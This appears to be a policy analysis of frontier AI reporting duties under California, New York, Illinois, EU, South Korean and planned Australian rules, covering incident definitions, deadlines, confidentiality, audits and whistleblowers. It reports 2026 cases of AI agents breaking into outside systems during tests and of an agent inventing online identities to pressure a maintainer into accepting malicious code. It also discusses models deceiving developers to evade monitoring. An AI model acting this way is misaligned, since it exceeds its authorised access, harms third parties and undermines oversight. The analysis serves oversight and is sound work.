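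A developer also needs a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The legislatures did not define that phrase, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides what qualifies. Suppose Fernhill trains its model further on computer code, using 2% of the original compute, and the model becomes much better at finding security flaws in software. Fernhill can release the new version without a report if its framework defines a substantial modification by the amount of compute, but not if the definition depends on test results.

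A signatory of the EU code sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market. The report is much bigger than California's transparency report, and most of it is confidential. In it, the provider has to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, including how much safety margin is left and what would make the argument fail. The provider also describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, the risks it identified, how it analysed them and what safeguards it put in place. It attaches any reports from outside evaluators, and it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can see some of what the model did.

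The Model Report also covers internal use. The code requires providers to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

A provider acting in good faith can submit an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. It must update the report whenever it has reason to think that its argument for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance because someone has found a new way around the safeguards. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

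In California, a large developer reports what its assessments found, while an EU signatory must argue that the model is safe enough to release. The signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept that argument, so if it submits the report on launch day, the public will be using the model before any official has finished reading the report.

### Reports that do not wait for a release

None of the American release reports covers a model's internal use before release, or a model that is never released. California's periodic summaries are meant to fill this gap. Developers submit them to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal that also takes incident reports, as described on the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries are confidential, and the law restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

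In California, a large developer can replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, while in New York it has to request the change and DIGIT has to agree. Under New York's current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois also gives its emergency management agency a say in the schedule, but the law is drafted clumsily enough that a company might dispute how much say the agency has.

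The duty has a weak point in all three states, because a developer has to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the duty doesn't itself require the developer to make one. That requirement comes indirectly, because the developer has to describe in its framework how it assesses these risks and then follow the framework. If Fernhill commits in its framework to an assessment every month, each quarterly summary should cover three. If it commits to one a year, it could have nothing to summarise in three quarters out of four. A sensible company would still send a note saying so, since otherwise officials couldn't tell a quarter without an assessment from a missed filing.

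South Korea's reports don't depend on a release either. Under the AI Basic Act, the developer of a model above the compute threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't set a quarterly or yearly interval for these submissions and leaves their details to the ministry. A foreign company above certain size thresholds has to name a representative in South Korea to submit the results for it. The ministry is still holding back most investigations and fines, so a developer that files late is unlikely to face serious consequences for now.

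### What a report on internal use should contain

The American legislatures said very little about what a summary of internal-use risk should contain. Fernhill could write that it had assessed the risk from internal use of its models under its framework and judged it to be low. If true, that sentence might well satisfy the law, but an official would learn almost nothing from it.

Charnock and colleagues listed questions that a more useful report would answer. They focus on models that do what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's training systems. They include any model that does this work, even if customers can use it too. Earlier researchers had defined internal deployment as use only inside the company, which would leave out a public chatbot that also writes much of its developer's training code.

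Their questions fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models relate to those on sale; scores on tests of AI research skill; any sudden advance in areas such as hacking; the share of the company's internal inference that goes to these models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
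| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to get a model past its own monitors; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids; what it plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour |

In answer to these questions, Fernhill might report (the figures are invented) that an internal model now writes 70% of the changes to the company's training code and works for up to nine hours at a time without human direction. It might add that its experts review one change in five, and that its monitoring system missed 3 of 40 attempts by staff to get past it. If the next summary showed that experts were reviewing only one change in twenty, an official would have good reason to call the company, even if there had been no incident and the company had released no model.

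Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that answering every question would burden companies, so they suggest starting with four. A developer would report which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the work on its training process a human expert reviews. The last seems the most valuable. It is a number, so officials can track it from one report to the next, and it bears directly on whether a flawed model could damage its successors unnoticed.

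Publishing some of this information could do harm. Details of compute use or model families might reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model's release. News that one company had moved a lot of computing power into internal research could push others to do the same. A precise description of a monitoring system would help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public a general summary and sending the details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators over secure channels. They also distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves and are mostly safe to describe in public, from specific monitors and classifiers, which often aren't.

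Splitting the report does less to prevent embarrassment. A company that has to report weak safeguards may avoid looking for them too closely, since even a confidential report goes to a regulator who may not like what it contains. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't remove this risk, but argue that finding problems early is in a developer's own interest. That is probably true of the company as a whole, though it may be less true of the manager who has to sign the report.

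Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use their internal models changes significantly. Fixed dates are easier for a regulator to enforce. Officials learn more from reports triggered by a change, but the company has to notice the change and admit that it is significant. To limit the work, Charnock and colleagues borrow Delaney and colleagues' idea of letting a report's length depend on how much has changed. The developer would write a full report after a big jump in capability, but after a quiet quarter it could mostly confirm that its previous safety argument still holds. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system, though they didn't try to measure it.

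A detailed report can still be wrong. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements leave a written record that officials can return to later. This seems a bit optimistic, since a record deters dishonesty only if someone eventually gets to compare it with the facts. Their own example of outside testing also shows that honesty isn't enough. David Rein, who works for the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Even a candid report from Anthropic before that test would have omitted them, because the company didn't know about them.

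### One year of filings

Suppose Fernhill has its headquarters in California and offices in New York and Chicago. It sells access to its models in the EU and South Korea, has signed the EU code, and offers nothing to the public in China. It released its current model on 1 October 2026 and keeps fine-tuning it. On 11 January 2027 its board approves the training run for a successor. Fernhill releases the successor on 1 June and makes a material change to its safety framework on 10 August.

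Fernhill can save some work on the internal-use summaries. California lets it set its own reasonable schedule, so it uses New York's deadlines there and asks Illinois to agree to them too. It sends the summary due in January only to California, assuming the other two states will not ask for one covering the last quarter of 2026, before their laws took effect.

| Date in 2027 | Filing | Recipient |
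|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois |
| 30 January | Internal-use summary for October to December 2026 | California |
| By 25 January | Notification of the planned successor model | European Commission |
| By 1 April | Six-month update to the Model Report on the current model | EU AI Office |
| 30 April | Internal-use summary for January to March | California, New York and Illinois |
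| 1 June | Transparency report on the new model, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois | The public |
| 1 June | Summary of the new model's training content | The public |
| 1 June | Model Report on the new model | EU AI Office |
| 30 July | Internal-use summary for April to June | California, New York and Illinois |
| By 17 August | Amended safety framework | EU AI Office |
| By 9 September | Amended safety framework, with a justification | The public |
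| 30 October | Internal-use summary for July to September | California, New York and Illinois |
| By 1 December | Six-month update to the Model Report on the new model | EU AI Office |
| By 31 December | Renewed disclosure statement | Illinois |
| As the ministry directs | Results of risk management | South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT |

Fernhill also has to keep its EU technical documentation ready all year and review its safety framework at least once, whether or not it changes anything. Ordinary business events can require more filings. For example, if a new investor bought 6% of the company in May, Fernhill would probably have to file updated disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, because its list of owners would be out of date.

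## Reporting safety incidents

Fernhill can plan for nearly all of those filings, but not for incident reports, which are due within days or hours of a company learning that something has gone wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require them from developers of the largest models. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline, because many alarming events don't qualify, probably including most that made headlines in 2026.

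### What counts as an incident

California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" in four parts, with nearly the same wording. In the version that the New York Legislature passed, an incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
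- a developer's losing control of its model, if somebody dies or is hurt as a result
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Under the statute, access to weights and loss of control are each reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts both in one sentence, and a reader could conclude that theft of weights alone is reportable. Davis Wright Tremaine lists them separately and includes the injury condition for each.

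The second item depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which in New York is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. New York's definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, as does California's, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

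Neither state makes clear whether a developer has to report an attack that could have killed hundreds but injured three. A company could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only if more than 50 people are killed or injured. Officials could reply that the risk did materialise and that luck kept the casualties low, but the company's reading seems more natural.

Illinois has the same four kinds of incident, according to the National Law Review, which notes that only "certain" unauthorised access to weights counts.

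The EU's term is "serious incident", and its definition is broader in most respects. It covers events that lead, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims, so one suicide encouraged by a chatbot could qualify. The same death would be hard to fit into any of the American categories. The EU's Code of Practice also expects signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's weights, even if no one is hurt. But neither the AI Act nor the code has a separate category for a model that deceives its developer. A provider that discovered such deception might have to update its Model Report, but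 the deception would count as a serious incident only if one of the listed harms followed.

None of these definitions covers near misses in general. Suppose Fernhill's staff block an attempt to access its weights, or an engineer stops a customer's AI agent just before it shuts down a water plant. Other developers could learn a lot from either event, but Fernhill would not have to report it. The American laws also exclude damage that builds up over many small incidents.

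### The deadlines

The table gives the deadline for a first report under each set of rules. New York's deadlines apply from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's seem to start on the same day.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | DIGIT |
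| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No specific event | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
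| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | As under the Act |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As under the Act |
| EU code, death | 10 days | As above | As under the Act |
| EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | As under the Act |

A developer in California could spend time working out whether it has discovered an incident, then argue that the 15 days began only when it was sure. In New York, under the State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this trigger and the shorter deadline as improvements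 on California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, describes the 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's law, which New York otherwise followed closely.

The 24-hour rule has a gap because it covers an imminent risk to life only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not meet the definition because nobody would have been hurt yet, so the rule would not literally apply. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, but the legislatures presumably meant to require it.

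A first report in New York can be short enough to write in three days. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports, but DIGIT only has to review those from developers.

DIGIT can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose to report under the federal rule would send the state a copy of each report.

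The EU code involves more follow-up. A signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, then sends a final report within 60 days.

### Fernhill's stolen weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, Fernhill's security team finds that someone copied the weights of its current model to an outside server over the weekend. As far as the company knows, nobody has been harmed.

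Fernhill doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York yet, because it hasn't resulted in death or injury. Its quarterly summaries cover only internal use, so they don't have to mention the theft either. Whether Fernhill must report to Illinois depends on whether that state's law counts only access that results in death or injury, as the two laws it borrowed from do. If the law counts other access too, Fernhill has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Filing would have little downside even if it isn't required.

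The only clear deadline comes from the European code, which Fernhill has signed. It gives Fernhill five days, until Saturday 6 March, to send the AI Office a first report.

At 2 p.m. on Monday 15 March, a hospital in Lyon tells Fernhill that criminals used the copied model to break into the hospital's network, and that a patient was injured as a result. The theft now appears to meet the American definition. Fernhill has to report it to New York, and almost certainly to Illinois, by 2 p.m. on Thursday 18 March, and to California by 30 March. The EU code also gives Fernhill until 30 March to report the serious harm to the patient's health. If the criminals are still inside the network and other patients are in danger, Fernhill must alert an appropriate authority by 2 p.m. on Tuesday.

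California's officials could therefore hear about the theft 29 days after Fernhill did, and only because someone was hurt. By then the thieves could have made many copies of the weights. If incident reports are meant to let a state respond in time, it is hard to defend requiring an injury before stolen weights must be reported.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, models from several developers reached outside systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in the testing infrastructure to get onto the internet, then combined weaknesses in both companies' systems while looking for the answers to the test. Hugging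 Face had already noticed the attack. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that the company first thought another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one, had attacked it deliberately.

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found the June intrusion into the Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's systems had failed to detect it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misaligned behaviour, in which its agents had acted against the company's intentions, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

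On 6 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service while the security firm Irregular was testing the model. A configuration mistake had let it reach the internet.

Anthropic had also made a disclosure by August, according to Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026). However, the best-documented case involving one of its models came from a government tester. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its cyber tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber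 safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the tests are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

Probably no law required a report of these events. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect. California's was, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. The Hugging Face case comes closest, since the models got around OpenAI's controls. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a deceptive technique, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mythos 5 clearly deceived someone, but it deceived a project maintainer, not its developer. In the Medicare case, the agent got around the Australian government's blocks rather than its developer's.

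The EU's rules fit the Hugging Face break-in more closely. A signatory to the code could reasonably treat it as a serious cybersecurity breach, with five days to report it. The signatory could also argue that this category covers attacks on its model, not attacks by it, or that the rules don't cover an experimental model it never sold in Europe. Meta hasn't signed the code, so it has just the Act's general duty, which applies only if one of the listed harms occurs.

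A faster deadline would have made little difference in the Medicare case without a broader definition of an incident. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August and told Australia on 10 September, attributing the delay to validating and investigating the facts. New York's 72-hour rule would have required notice more than three weeks earlier, but its definition of an incident doesn't include unauthorised access to a government system.

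The government caused part of the delay. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia then took until 15 September to pass the notice on to the national cyber security centre, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). If the law had required OpenAI to report to a named recipient, such as California's reporting portal, the company would at least have known where to send the notice.

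### Australia's review and the law it plans

The Australian government commissioned a Rapid Review in September. The prime minister's department led it, together with the country's cyber, intelligence and AI safety officials and Services Australia. On 10 November 2026 the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It has not released the findings or the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

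Recommendations 3, 4 and 8, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), deal with developers' reporting and liability. Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that come forward. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

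Most of the other recommendations EconoTimes describes are about the government's own readiness. They include AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems exposed to the public internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards they plan for.

Accepting the recommendations did not create a reporting duty, but the government separately announced on the same day that it would legislate one as part of its planned AI Standards, which a new regulator would enforce. Frontier AI companies would have to notify the regulator of incidents "rapidly". Besides the security controls mentioned earlier, they would also have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond to updated standards.

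Ministers expect to introduce the law in parliament in 2027. As Piper Alderman points out, they still have to decide which companies it covers, what counts as a notifiable incident, and what "rapidly" means. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed rules. It would be strange if the final definition of a notifiable incident excluded the intrusion, but a law modelled closely on California's would exclude it.

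A parliamentary committee had sent Albanese its early advice in October. Its members, from both main sides of politics, wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts might notice incidents that a company had missed or was slow to report. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The government's announcement includes independent evaluation of models but doesn't mention placing experts inside companies.

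### Mandatory reports and the power to investigate

In Australia, a developer can currently choose whether to disclose an intrusion by one of its agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory disclosure. A company that discloses its mistakes voluntarily gets bad headlines that a quieter competitor avoids, and a duty that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage.

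The Hugging Face case suggests another reason to require fast reports. A company under attack by an AI agent may be unable to tell whose agent it is, or whether anyone meant it to attack. Hugging Face wrongly suspected a Chinese laboratory, which did no lasting damage, but a government that made the same mistake about an attack on its power grid might retaliate against the wrong country. The developer could settle the question quickly from its logs, provided that it has checked them and is required to report what it found.

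A duty to report also does little to establish whether the report is complete. Early accounts of the Australian incident, for example, later changed. In September, the defence minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be entirely normal. By November, the Guardian was reporting that the agent had accessed three other systems as well as Services Australia's data, according to Bot Mutiny. Services Australia also found that the agent had written files to an internal server. Officials who have only the developer's report know only what the developer has found and chosen to include.

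A regulator could test that account if it had the power to demand logs, interview staff and examine the model. New York's incident provisions require DIGIT to review each developer's report but don't give it those powers. Australia's federal police said in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. A specialist regulator with its own powers would not have to wait for a formal report. But it would need skilled investigators, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where those people are in the government's plan.

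### Over-reporting, vague terms and liability

A broad definition could produce more reports than anyone can usefully read. The UK institute recorded 19 troubling actions in its own tests, and a large developer runs far more tests than the institute does. If every attempt by a model to get around a restriction were reportable, serious cases might be lost among thousands of trivial ones. Reporting also adds work for people who are already busy during an incident. Australia's Home Affairs department has acknowledged that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from responding to incidents and improving defences, according to geomastery's *A harder target*.

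Regulators could reduce the burden of reporting by setting different deadlines for different events, as the EU code does. A developer might report stolen weights or unauthorised access to an outside system within 72 hours, and report near misses every quarter, with a line or two on each. Officials would still get the information they need to spot patterns, and engineers could finish fixing a problem before writing about it.

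When the definition of an incident is vague, a cautious company reports everything that might qualify, while a less cautious one decides that nothing does. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is especially open to interpretation, because the developer judges how much the risk has increased. Existing cyber rules can also miss serious AI incidents. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* notes that Australia's crisis framework defines cyber incidents as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that gave someone expert help with a biological weapon would affect none of these. Lawmakers would probably do better to list concrete events, such as a model gaining access to a system its developer had not authorised it to use, than to rely on a general description of risk.

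Liability may be the hardest of these problems, since a prompt and candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. New York lets a developer report an incident and still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a deliberate softening of the law. In the Lyon case, Fernhill could report the theft on time and later blame the criminals or the hospital's security.

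Australia's recommendations would create conflicting incentives. A "failure to prevent" offence would give companies a strong reason to take precautions, but it would also make early reporting much riskier, because a report might describe the harm the company had failed to prevent. Legal protection for disclosures could reduce that risk. The parliamentary committee recommended expanding Australia's existing "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use information a company volunteers about an incident to take enforcement action against it.

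Aviation has a similar arrangement for near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise them for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Australia could similarly protect reports of near misses and honest mistakes while leaving companies liable for recklessness, but its November announcement did not mention limited-use protections.

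## Confidentiality, checking and penalties

On 30 January 2027, Fernhill will send California its summary of internal-use risk for the last quarter of 2026. A few officials may read it, but the public won't see it, and nobody in the state government has to check that it is true. Other governments handle the reports they receive differently, and the penalties for filing a false report vary even more.

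### Who reads the reports

In California, AI reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. The office lists its portal for these reports under its cybersecurity centre. Illinois also uses its emergency management agency, but developers there must send incident reports to the attorney general as well. In New York, reports go to DIGIT, which is part of a financial regulator, and in the EU they go to the AI Office.

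All three state laws require officials to review developers' incident reports, but none expressly requires anyone to read the quarterly summaries. Officials presumably will read them, but the omission is odd if the summaries are meant to give early warning.

These offices may also lack the staff to make much use of what they receive. DIGIT got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026, less than four months before New York's law takes effect, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* that existing staff at the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law and that DIGIT planned more hires. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance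 team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, but had not said how large the office would be.

If ten large developers each file four summaries a year, DIGIT will receive forty, which a small team can manage. It is harder to find people who can judge whether a monitoring system that misses 3 attempts in 40 is good enough, because developers want to hire the same people and can pay them more. New York will get some help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital and will review safety frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers. The EU's AI Office can call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

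### What stays secret

Public-records laws normally let journalists and other members of the public ask to see documents that the government holds. All three states made exceptions for AI reports:

| State | Exempt from public-records requests | What officials may pass to other parts of government | What officials publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, reports from employees | Incident reports and employees' reports | Anonymised yearly reports on incidents and on employees' reports, from 2027 |
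| New York | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | List of registered developers; yearly report from 2028 |
| Illinois | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, reports from employees, unredacted audit reports | Incident reports | List of registered developers; yearly report from 2029 |

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to government records. The Legislature reasoned that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security hole, but a weaker one to withhold, say, the share of code changes that a human expert reviews.

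The exemptions contain two apparent drafting mistakes. The New York Legislature exempted internal-use reports made under Section 1421, but the duty to send them is in Section 1422. The Illinois General Assembly exempted employees' reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably work out what the legislators meant, and other exemptions may apply, but an Illinois employee considering a report might not want to rely on that.

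California's office can forward an incident report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't give it the same express permission for internal-use summaries. If Fernhill's January summary described something alarming, the office might have to work out whether it could tell the federal government. In New York, DIGIT can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other government body, and it has to consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

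*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using this discretion to share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. States without their own AI laws could then learn about risks from models their residents use.

California's yearly report leaves out the names of developers, but readers may still be able to identify them because so few companies file. If the report mentioned one incident involving internal use, and only one company had been in the news for such an incident, most readers would correctly guess which company it was. The first report may not mention any incidents because the law defines them so narrowly.

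Developers publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports themselves, and all three states let them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers who redact must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

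No official has to approve the redactions. Suppose Fernhill blacks out the test score at which it would delay a release, and cites public safety. A reader can't tell whether publishing the score would help an attacker or just embarrass the company. California's emergency office has no express right to see the full document either. In New York, by contrast, DIGIT can write rules that make developers send it their frameworks and further information after an incident.

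In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. They have more to protect because Model Reports under the EU code are much more detailed than American summaries.

A collection of such reports would be worth stealing. A criminal could learn which safeguards to attack, and a rival could learn how a competitor tests its models. Developers already hold this information, along with the weights, but reporting puts copies in another place, which may be less secure. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 without the government noticing. Sharing reports between states, as Narayan suggests, would create more copies. Officials could avoid some of this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's office and leaving it there.

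### Demanding documents and testing models

The EU has the strongest powers to check what developers report. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents from providers and access to their models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If Fernhill wrote in its Model Report that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the AI Office could run similar tests and compare the results. It can also fine a provider for withholding access or giving inaccurate information.

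The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses its questions with the provider. It held these for a year before its formal powers began, and said they might intensify afterwards. Officials can learn a lot from a cooperative company this way. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so some older models are still outside these powers.

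An evaluation is also limited to models the AI Office knows about and can access, and a model may behave differently in a test than it does inside the company with its safeguards turned off.

The state laws don't give the offices that receive reports comparable power to test models. In practice, a state's attorney general would have to investigate, probably after something had gone wrong.

### Independent audits in Illinois

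Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent private auditor every year to check their compliance. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

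The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied with the rules, any material departures from them, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

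If Fernhill promised in its framework to assess internal-use risk every month, for example, the auditor could ask for twelve assessments. If it found only nine, it would describe the gap, explain it and recommend improvements. The audit checks whether Fernhill keeps its promises, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether monthly assessments are enough or whether the model is safe.

The audit also covers only one section of the act. That section includes the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could give Fernhill a clean report without looking for incidents it had failed to disclose.

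This duty "has no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, though both states considered one. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual audit among the requirements of New York's law, but the amended version does not require one.

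Illinois gave auditors much less time to prepare than the California draft would have. When the law passed, the industry had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers at the federal level, and the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, but neither arrangement is legally required yet.

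### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a report is false long before officials do. California protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to the emergency office, which holds the company's own reports.

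Only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered. Suppose a Fernhill engineer who maintains training software notices that the system for monitoring internal models has been off for a month. If Fernhill's framework promises constant monitoring, the lapse is a violation, and California's older, more general whistleblower law should protect the engineer. If the framework doesn't mention monitoring, the engineer has seen a danger but perhaps no violation, and may have no protection. A colleague on the safety team could be protected for reporting the same danger.

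If a covered employee in California sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with any director or officer accused of wrongdoing in it.

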